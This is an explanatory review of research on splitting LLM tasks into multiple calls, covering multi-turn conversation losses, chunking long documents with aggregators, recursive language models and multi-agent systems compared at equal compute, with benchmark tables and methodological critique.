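In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 15 models with 600 requests. The models wrote code, database queries, software commands and table captions, solved school mathematics problems, and summarised documents. The researchers divided each request into pieces, and for most tasks another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In the house problem, an example from the 2026 conference version, the user first asks how much profit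 Josh made, then adds the price, the repairs and the increase in value in later messages.

Scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the original request in one prompt. Dividing a request could itself lose information, so Laban and colleagues also put all the pieces into one prompt as a list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original scores, so nearly all of the loss came from spreading the pieces across a conversation, not from rewording the request.

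The models also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's best results on a request (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled.

They tried two ways of repeating the request on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original, in one prompt | 86.8% | 93.0% |
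| All the pieces in one prompt | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, with all the pieces repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model would get in a single prompt, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower than with the pieces in one prompt. The scoring even favours the conversations, because a correct answer at any point counts. The earlier exchanges must therefore lower accuracy. By the end of these conversations the model has enough information, which a call in a pipeline may not, but it also has its own earlier guesses in its context.

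Early answers seem to be part of the problem. In the code and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they first attempted one in the last fifth. A model that tries to calculate Josh's profit before it is given the increase in value has to assume a sale price, and may keep that assumption later. The link between early answers and lower scores is only a correlation, since some requests may both lead to early answers and be harder to answer correctly.

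In a smaller test with 31 complex requests, models did much worse even when a request was split across only two messages. But translation didn't suffer when the models received a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time. They could translate most sentences independently, and later sentences didn't make the earlier translations wrong.

Sub-prompts in separate calls may not cause the loss seen in these conversations, because a new call doesn't contain the model's earlier attempts unless the developer includes them. Laban and colleagues recommend that a user whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to consolidate all the requirements, then start a new conversation with the result.

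### Retests on newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found larger losses on four of the original tasks, even though they revealed the pieces in a logical order. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%. (The paper gives 92.7% as the first figure, but the four task scores average about 91%.)

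A model then rewrote the conversation as one complete request before another call answered it. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%. The rewriting prompt included rules drawn from a few earlier failures. With GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the average from 53.6% to 73.9%, while an ordinary summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7% and made database queries worse. A summary passed to the next step can leave out a requirement, just as a list of quantities can leave out a relationship.

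Liu and colleagues may be right about real conversations when they argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because users leave out information the model would need to work out what they want. But missing information doesn't explain these results well. By the end of each test conversation the model has every piece, and the original experiment showed that models do almost as well with those pieces in one prompt as with the original request.

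A third retest found that some newer models handle late details much better. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) separated three things a user might do after the first message: add details, change details already given, or switch to a related task. Each happened twice per conversation, and they scored only the final answer. The table shows accuracy for GPT-5.5.

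| Task (number of problems) | One prompt | Details added | Details changed | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (200) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries (100) | 80.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Searching for answers (100) | 65.0% | 46.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fixing software (50) | 86.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

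Adding details later lowered accuracy only slightly, except when the model had to search for information. Switching tasks lowered it more in mathematics and database queries. After a switch, restating the complete current request in every message raised accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% reached with one prompt. The software row covers only 50 problems, so each is worth two percentage points and most of the differences in that row could be chance.

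These results are hard to reconcile with the large losses that Liu and colleagues found. In their test, GPT-5.2's score on school mathematics fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. In the test by Tack and colleagues, the older GPT-5.1's score fell only from 98.0% to 97.0% when the user added details later, so better models can't explain the difference.

Tack and colleagues added details in only two later messages, while the original method gives nearly every fact its own message. Their simulated user also introduced new details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signal that the earlier request was incomplete. Such signals may help, but in the original study a general warning that the request might arrive in pieces improved scores by only about 1%. Nobody has run both kinds of conversation on the same models and problems, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a current model loses when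 a user simply adds details one at a time.

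## Splitting a long document and merging the answers

If a problem is short, every call in a chain of reasoning steps can include it in full. But a document may be too long for one call, or long enough that the model reads it poorly. The developer then has to cut it into chunks and rely on an aggregator to build an answer from the other calls' outputs.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* Their pipeline starts with a planner, a model call that reads the original single prompt and writes two new ones. One is for the workers, which each read one chunk, and the other is for the aggregator, which merges their answers. Qwen2.5 72B always did the planning, and the model being tested did everything else. The planner revised its prompts once, after seeing some problems that the pipeline had got wrong. More revisions would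 have risked fitting the prompts to those problems.

### What each worker has to return

Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list. One chunk contains 3, 8 and 12, and the other contains 5, 9 and 20, so the answer is 5. If the workers get the original question, they return 8 and 9, and no aggregator can recover the 5. The planner in the paper instead prompts each worker for its two smallest numbers. The workers return 3, 8, 5 and 9, and the aggregator picks 5. Two numbers per chunk are always enough, because only one number in the whole list is smaller than the answer. Finding the tenth-smallest number would require ten numbers from each worker.

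For some questions, the workers need to return counts instead of a final answer. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small model to split documents. One training question asks how many sections have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. A section may run across two chunks, so a worker that sees only part of it can't always tell which count is higher. So each worker has to return both counts for each section, and the aggregator adds them up before comparing them. Similarly, if the researcher wants to know which cause the 13 interviews mention most often, each call should return a count for every cause, because a cause that comes second in every interview could still be the most mentioned overall.

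Planners can also write bad prompts. For a multiple-choice question about what people plan to wear to a master's graduation, the planner gave every worker an instruction to focus on one of the four options, without specifying which. A worker that followed it could ignore evidence for the other three. Even so, on number finding and a set of multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues got better results with the planner's prompts than with simple handwritten ones.

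### Three sources of loss

Xu and colleagues separate the damage from splitting into three parts. Let A be the pipeline's actual score. Let B be the score that the same aggregator would get if every worker answered perfectly, and C the score that the best possible aggregator would get from those perfect answers. D is the score of the correct answer, which is normally 1. Then

A ÷ D = (C ÷ D) × (B ÷ C) × (A ÷ B)

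share of the score retained = link ratio × merging ratio × chunk ratio

B and C cancel, so the equation is true by definition. The link ratio falls when the workers' answers leave out something that no aggregator could recover, such as a cross-part link. The merging ratio falls when the aggregator makes mistakes, and the chunk ratio falls when workers make mistakes about their own text. Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum of losses:

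total loss = link loss + merging loss + chunk loss

Here are two invented cases.

| | Link ratio | Merging ratio | Chunk ratio | Share retained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few links between chunks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.38 |
| Many links between chunks | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.84 |

If a single call retains 0.60 of the score, splitting scores higher than the single call when there are few links and lower when there are many. With many links, even perfect workers and a perfect aggregator would only match the single call.

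A developer can't calculate these ratios from a final score, because B and C require perfect answers for every chunk. A short program can supply these for number finding, but for few other tasks. Mistakes are also easy to misclassify. Xu and colleagues treat the second-smallest-number error as a merging problem, but under their own definitions it lowers the link ratio, since even a perfect aggregator can't find 5 when it receives only 8 and 9. A better worker prompt fixes the problem.

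### Whether splitting must win on long enough documents

Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some document length, splitting gives a lower loss than a single call if two conditions hold. The single call's loss must grow faster than linearly with the document's length, and each additional chunk must add no more than a fixed amount of loss. The split pipeline's loss then grows at most linearly, so the single call's loss eventually exceeds it, even if the single call uses a stronger model.

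The proven advantage of splitting may not matter much, because both methods could be nearly useless at the length where splitting becomes better. If each chunk reduces the remaining score by 2%, a document with 100 chunks keeps only 13% of the original score (0.98¹⁰⁰).

We can check the first condition using the published scores. If loss grows faster than linearly, doubling the length should eventually more than double the loss. The table shows losses calculated from single-call scores on two tasks. In number finding, the model looks for the number with a given rank, such as the third largest, in a list. In key-value lookup, it returns the value stored under a given key.

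| Model and task | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number finding | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, number finding | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, number finding | 0.65 | 0.94 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini, key-value lookup | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, key-value lookup | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, key-value lookup | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

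In the last doubling of input length, loss more than doubles in four of the six rows. GPT-4o's loss rises by a factor of 1.8, but that includes the mistakes it makes even on short lists, and subtracting its loss at 1,000 tokens (0.40) leaves a remainder that more than triples. GPT-4 Turbo's loss slightly less than doubles, and it needs no such correction because the model made no mistakes on short inputs. GPT-4o made no lookup errors at any length.

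The condition looks weaker for newer models. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 whole documents from OOLONG, a benchmark in which the model classifies the entries in a long text and answers questions about the totals. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. The loss only slightly more than doubled, from 0.33 to 0.74, although the document became 32 times as long. On RULER, an easier set of long-text tests, GPT-5.4 scored 0.954 at both lengths.

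Some scoring rules also cap the loss. Guessing among four options gets 25% right, so a model that guesses has a loss of about 1.39 however long the document is. Splitting can still be more accurate when a single call's loss grows slowly, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested models on six tasks with documents of 128,000 tokens, cut into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The models found numbers, looked up values by key, answered open and multiple-choice questions, summarised texts, and identified a speaker whose name the researchers had masked in a script. The table compares the score from one call with the range of scores across the seven chunk sizes. The scores are accuracy, except for open questions (F1) and summaries (ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary).

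| Task | GPT-4o-mini, one call | GPT-4o-mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number finding | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Key-value lookup | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
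| Masked speaker | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

Splitting helped with number finding at every chunk size. With splitting, both models beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in one call, but this comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also gain from splitting.

On key-value lookup, splitting raised Llama's score from 0.15 in a single call to at least 0.91. GPT-4o already scored 1.00 in a single call, so splitting could not improve its score. The paper describes key-value lookup as a task on which splitting changes little, but that is true only of the choice of chunk size.

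The gains on questions and summaries depended on the chunk size. On open questions, Llama did better with 16,000-token chunks than with a single call, matched the single call with 8,000-token chunks, and did worse with the other five sizes. The smallest chunks usually gave the lowest scores on these tasks, perhaps because each worker had too little context and the aggregator had to merge 128 answers.

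Splitting never helped with identifying the masked speaker. The clues are in how the characters talk to one another throughout the script, so a worker with a short excerpt sees few of them. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, just below the 0.18 it got from the whole script.

The researchers also tried sending the model only the passages that a search program selected as relevant. This raised Llama's key-value score from 0.15 to about 0.8, but lowered its score on open questions from 0.56 to at most 0.38. A worker that reads every chunk can find evidence that shares no obvious wording with the question.

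### Overlap and chunk size

Developers often let each chunk run a little way into the next, so that a cut is less likely to separate related sentences. Suppose a new chunk starts every c tokens and extends o tokens into the next one. If two passages are d tokens apart, the chance that no chunk contains both is

(d − o) ÷ c

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With chunks of 16,000 tokens and no overlap, a cut separates passages 500 tokens apart only 3% of the time. An overlap of 1,000 tokens reduces that to zero. For passages 10,000 tokens apart, the same overlap reduces the chance only from 63% to 56%. A short overlap therefore mostly protects links that a cut would rarely have broken.

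In the one test that Xu and colleagues report, a 1,000-token overlap between chunks helped little. With 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, its summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25, and its score on the masked-speaker task didn't change. With 4,000-token chunks, its scores on open questions and summaries both fell slightly.

An overlap can also make two workers count the same item. Sandlund avoids this by assigning each item to the worker whose chunk it starts in. If the last item runs past the end of the chunk, the worker keeps reading, 200 tokens at a time, until it has the whole item. Cutting between interviews, instead of after a fixed number of words, would also keep every report intact.

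To choose a chunk size, Xu and colleagues run the pipeline on just a few random documents at each size and keep the size with the best average score. They tested this method with three models on open questions and summaries, for six cases in total. It found the best size in one case with three documents per size, in four cases with five, and in five cases with ten. In the other two cases with five documents, the chosen size scored 0.01 and 0.04 below the best. Together AI, where several of the researchers work, published a summary of the research, and that summary, *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), describes five documents as sufficient.

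A developer could improve this test by trying every chunk size on the same documents. The published method draws different documents for each size, so one size may look better because its documents were easier. The developer could also test the uncut documents, which the published method doesn't include, to see whether splitting helps at all.

### Tests on newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2024. When a newer model can read the whole document, splitting may not improve accuracy. *ChunkRank* (2026) compares the two methods using Claude Haiku 4.5, with documents of more than 8,000 tokens and chunks of up to 6,000. It uses two sets of 100 questions, and the answer to each question is in one passage. On the first set, exact-match accuracy was 36% with chunks and 35% with the whole document in one call. On the second, it was 59% with chunks and 57% with one call. Both methods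 used almost the same number of input tokens.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the single call scored 55.1% and splitting scored 34.6%. The test put splitting at a disadvantage, because the documents averaged only 1,300 tokens and the chunks were 256 tokens long.

The aggregator in this test was a program that took the first answer any worker returned. It worked because workers often returned nothing when their chunk didn't contain the answer. On one set of questions, when at least two workers answered, taking the first answer was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% for choosing the answer closest in meaning to the question. A worker prompt should therefore make it easy to report nothing, especially since models tend to list something when asked for causal claims.

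Splitting can handle linked facts better if the workers get more than one question. In *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a lead model that never sees the document sends the same question to a worker on every chunk, reads their findings, and then decides what to ask next. For the interviews, it could first ask why patients missed appointments, and the worker with the nurse's report would answer that the morning bus had stopped running. The lead model could then ask why the bus had stopped, and the worker with the driver's report would mention the bridge, so neither worker would need both reports.

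To isolate the effect of splitting the text, Li and colleagues kept the lead model and varied how much text each worker received. The lead model and the workers were versions of Qwen3.5 4B, a small model.

| Document length | 4,000-token chunks | 65,000-token chunks | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 85.7% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| 56,000 tokens | 85.7% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| 112,000 tokens | 85.4% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
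| 224,000 tokens | 83.1% | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| 896,000 tokens | 85.4% | 83.1% | 53.1% |

A 7,000-token document fits in one 65,000-token chunk, so the gap between the last two columns in that row is chance. Chunking makes a clear difference only at 112,000 tokens and above. The 53.1% at 896,000 tokens probably exaggerates the effect of length, because the model normally accepts only 262,000 tokens and the researchers had to extend that limit.

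A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with maximum reasoning, lost much less when it read the whole document in one call, falling from 82.0% at 7,000 tokens to 78.9% at 896,000. The version of the split system with a 9-billion-parameter lead model averaged 86.8%, compared with 80.5% for DeepSeek. But the lead model had trained on HotpotQA, the source of these questions, and it was already ahead on the shortest documents. On a second set of questions that it hadn't trained on, the averages were almost equal, at 88.5% and 88.2%. DeepSeek did better there on most of the shorter documents, while the split system led 88.0% to 80.5% at 896,000 tokens.

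Workers can also read in sequence, each passing notes to the next. This suits tasks such as tracking a value that changes through a document, but the notes may omit a fact that only later turns out to matter. Li and colleagues reversed the order of the relevant paragraphs in documents of 894,000 tokens. Two systems that read in sequence became much less accurate, while the accuracy of the one that questioned every chunk again in each round hardly changed. In the interviews, a worker that reads the driver's report first might not record the bridge closure, because nobody has mentioned missed appointments yet.

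In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) let the model choose which parts of a document to read. They stored each document as a file, and the model used command-line tools to open passages or search for words. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised its progress and started a new one. Across seven benchmarks, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher this way than with the full input in one call. Claude Opus 4.5's results ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40.0 points higher.

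Some of that gain may come from the tools, which can search and count exactly. Some of the test documents were also longer than the 200,000 tokens that Opus 4.5 accepts. The total text in a conversation stayed roughly the same length as the documents got longer, which suggests that most questions depended on a small part of the document. A request for every causal relationship in a set of interviews requires reading all of them, because any passage might contain one.

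### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combine selective reading with splitting. A program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model initially sees only the length of the text, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that prints passages, searches for words, or cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece to another model call. The program runs the code, keeps the results in variables, and shows the model a shortened printout. The model uses this to decide what to do next, and the process repeats until it marks an answer as final.

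A few lines of code can loop over thousands of pieces, and the answers don't all have to fit in the model's own context. At recursion depth 0, the model can write code but can't make further calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At greater depths, the model it calls can also write code and make further calls.

The table shows results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the additional calls. The task in OOLONG-Pairs is to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and its results are F1 scores.

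| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

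GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, so a single call couldn't read any of the 1,000-document collections or the longest code. The large gains in those columns come mostly from reaching the text at all, and code without further calls provides nearly all of them. OOLONG is a better test of splitting because its documents fit in one call. There, code alone did worse than the single call, while depth 1 gained 12 points. The model has to judge the meaning of each OOLONG entry, which a keyword search can't do reliably.

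When splitting a document breaks links between its parts, a program can restore some of them. In OOLONG-Pairs, for example, separate calls can label the entries one by one, and code can then compare the labels for every pair. This works only when the labels are enough to determine the link.

An OOLONG question cost $0.14 on average in one call and $0.43 at depth 1, though the cost varied widely between questions. Greater depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but hurt Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG, where its score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding mistakes, which spread to the additional calls. They also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it would otherwise make thousands for a simple task.

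*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that deep recursion adds more computing power than methods such as summarising the context, while recursion to a fixed depth does not. The proof concerns what a model could compute in principle, so it doesn't account for the chance of a mistake in each call.

Those mistakes were common when *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the tests with other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG in one call, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% in one call, because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and 42.1% at depth 1. Each result is based on only 20 problems, so small differences mean little.

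Recursion also hurt performance on finding a single item hidden in a long text, a task both models had done perfectly in one call. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one case, the model listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data instead of the invented "magic number" in the text. Kimi sometimes returned the code for printing an answer instead of the answer.

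The losses were even larger in *DAR* (2026), a study of tasks that require applying written rules. With a recursive setup, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on a test called Airline, and from 69.2% to 11.4% on another with numerical answers. Accuracy barely changed on a test with only two possible answers, from 70.0% to 68.3%. The method may have more trouble producing exact answers, though guesses are also more likely to be right when there are only two choices.

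Other versions have done better on OOLONG. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) replaced the additional calls with complete agents that can plan, run code and open files. With GPT-5, accuracy rose to 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for the coding agent Codex. Codex is a stronger baseline than a single call because it could also inspect the text with code.

Models seem to need help deciding how to split a document. Sandlund gave several models the ability to read parts of a document and call copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read everything in one call, and sometimes passed the whole original question to another call. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document more sensibly, but it made so many calls that a 100-question test cost $300, and it still overcounted. After training on examples of good splits, a much smaller model limited to 8,000 tokens per call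 came within a point of GPT-5.4 on OOLONG at 320,000 tokens (0.470 against 0.479). At 160,000 tokens it was nine points behind. Each score is based on only 30 questions.

Training didn't solve the merging problem. On a RULER task that involves finding the most common words in a text, the small model's score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000 because it combined the workers' results in a way that lost information.

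Hints about how to split a problem can make a recursive model more accurate without any training. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% in one call, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints. Without hints, recursion did worse than one call in mathematics (5.6% against 26.0%) and computer science (11.0% against 40.4%). With hints, it did better than one call in both, at 32.0% and 46.0%.

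A developer can also decide how to split the document instead of leaving that to the model. *LCM* (2026) compares Claude Code, an agent that chooses how to split a file, with a system in which a fixed program sends the items to separate model calls and collects the results. The fixed program had no advantage below 32,000 tokens. On longer inputs, its accuracy remained stable, while Claude Code had to write correct splitting code every time and track the results in its own context.

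## Whether the gain survives equal computation and stronger models

A developer who can use three times as much computation on a split task can also use that much on the single prompt. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues gave their baselines at least as much computation as their recursive method, but most of the experiments in earlier sections gave the single prompt only one attempt. How much extra computation the single prompt should get depends on the kind of split.

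### What the extra calls cost

Suppose the input has C tokens, the shared instructions have q tokens, and the developer makes k calls. The total number of input tokens is

single prompt = C + q

k calls that each include the whole input = k(C + q)

k calls that each include a different chunk = C + kq

The 13 interviews come to roughly 50,000 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, the designs from earlier sections compare as follows.

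| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Compared with the single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 51,000 | 1.0 |
| One report per call | 13 | 63,000 | 1.2 |
| Three sets of questions, all reports each time | 3 | 153,000 | 3.0 |
| Overlapping groups of four reports | 13 | 213,000 | 4.2 |
| Every pair of reports | 78 | 678,000 | 13.3 |

Giving each report its own call therefore adds little to the input, while asking three sets of questions triples it.

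The caching discount for prompts that begin with the same text can remove much of that increase. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the three question calls cost about as much as 61,000 ordinary tokens. The discount applies only if each prompt puts the reports first and its own questions last. It saves less with overlapping groups, because most of them begin with different reports.

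*Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) explains that separate runs of a workflow can share instructions and reference documents, but only later calls in the same run can reuse what the model has written, because that text changes from run to run. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proposes running all the steps in one conversation when they use the same model, so that each step can reuse the text before it. This saves computation but gives up the narrower prompts.

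Parallel calls can also finish sooner. At 50 tokens per second, a model takes 26 seconds to write one list of 1,300 tokens, but about 2 seconds to write 13 lists of 100 tokens in parallel, plus the time to merge them. Calls that depend on one another must run in sequence, so their delays add up. Sending every call at once can lose the caching discount, because the provider has to process the shared text once before other calls can reuse it.

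### Giving the single prompt the same budget

A developer can also use extra computation on a single prompt, by letting the model reason longer or by taking a majority vote over several attempts. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. A majority vote over five attempts would be right about 84% of the time. A split system that makes five calls and gets 80% right would be ten points more accurate than one attempt at the original prompt, but about four points less accurate than the five-attempt vote.

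Voting doesn't always make the best use of the available computation. Yang and colleagues point out that it assumes the most frequent answer is likely to be correct, which is wrong when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a small model worked on mathematics problems in rounds and summarised its progress between them. With a total of 256,000 reasoning tokens, one long series of rounds was significantly more accurate than a vote over 16 shorter attempts. Comparing splitting only with voting may therefore underestimate what the model can do without dividing the problem.

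Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule for comparisons in which the computation budgets can't be exactly equal. To show that a system of several calls has an advantage, researchers must compare it with a baseline that uses at least as much computation. They need only show that the system fails to beat a baseline using no more computation than it does to conclude that it has no advantage.

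Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this rule to re-examine nine published studies of multi-agent systems, in which several agents exchange messages or combine their work. Each agent is a model with its own prompt and role, and it may make many calls and use tools. Five of the studies compared their systems with both a single attempt and repeated sampling. The multi-agent system beat the single attempt in 123 of 318 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when it was compared with repeated sampling. Most of those 53 leads over the single attempt were so small that they could have been due to chance.

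In a study by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%, but a majority vote over five independent answers reached 74.7%. The debate started from those same five answers, so the vote also took less computation.

These results don't settle the question for prompt splitting, because agents in a debate usually all receive the same full prompt. The nine studies also aren't a representative sample, since six were designed to test multi-agent systems sceptically.

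In a separate experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did divide the evidence. Each of five agents saw four facts that pointed to a wrong choice and two of the six facts that pointed to the right one. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens when one call contained all the evidence. When the five agents each had part of the evidence and could discuss it, they were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens.

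The agents could have pooled their facts, but every agent mentioned both of the facts it was given in only 6% of the problems. This test is deliberately difficult for a small model, but it has the same structure as the bridge and bus problem. Letting the call with the nurse's report exchange messages with the call with the driver's report helps only if both calls mention the facts that connect the two reports.

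### Questions that need several facts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The single call could use the whole budget. In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into ordered steps that shared the budget. In the parallel design, the steps were meant to be independent and ran at the same time.

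The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections in which each answer depends on several facts. The table shows average accuracy over both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking-token limit | Single call | Sequential steps | Parallel sub-tasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
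| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With some exceptions, splitting was ahead only at 100 tokens, where the models had too little room to reason usefully in any design. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with 5,000 tokens, which got 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions right through debate and 41.9% in a single call. But parallel sub-tasks, the design closest to divide-and-conquer prompting, gave it no advantage, at 41.7%.

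The limit was a maximum, so the systems could use different numbers of tokens. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as many visible thinking tokens in the sequential design as in the single call. The sequential design still did worse, getting 72 questions right that the single call got wrong but missing 124 that the single call got right. In 23 of those 124, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning but not in the final response.

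Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to prefer a single call. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single call can see, and M the messages that a split system writes from C. If later calls see only M, then

information in M about Y ≤ information in C about Y

A message M can omit evidence from its source C but can't add any, so the best possible reader of C does at least as well as the best possible reader of M. Real models aren't ideal readers, though, and may use a short message better than a long document.

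To test this limit, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context given to Qwen3-30B. The single call still did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential design was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic did not. Sequential steps seem to help most when misleading text disrupts a single line of reasoning, and much less when the text is just longer.

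*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) also found that a single agent did better on ordinary long documents at an equal compute budget. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, a single agent scored 48.0% on one set of documents, and a generated workflow of several agents scored 40.5%. On a set of financial documents, the single agent scored 38% and the workflow scored 33%. But the workflow gained 39 points on a dataset that the researchers had made harder so that it would require several agents. Each of the original tests used only 200 questions.

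### Financial research and crafting recipes

In the largest comparison of task types, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of task, model and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same tools and the same limit on total iterations, so a single agent could take more turns than each member of a team.

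In the centralised design, a coordinator gave sub-tasks to other agents and combined their results. Kim and colleagues also tested agents that discussed their work, agents that worked separately, and a hybrid with a coordinator and discussion. The table shows average success rates.

| Task | One agent | With a coordinator | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (coordinator) |
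| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (discussion) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (discussion) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (separate agents) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Separate agents can investigate different parts of a financial analysis. One agent searched the news, another read company filings, and a third looked at the effects on operations. An agent working alone tended to look into each source less thoroughly.

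The crafting tasks require a short sequence of moves, each of which depends on the current state. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. The coordinator instead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. All of the agents could already see the inventory and the lookup was instant, so most of the division added work without making any step easier.

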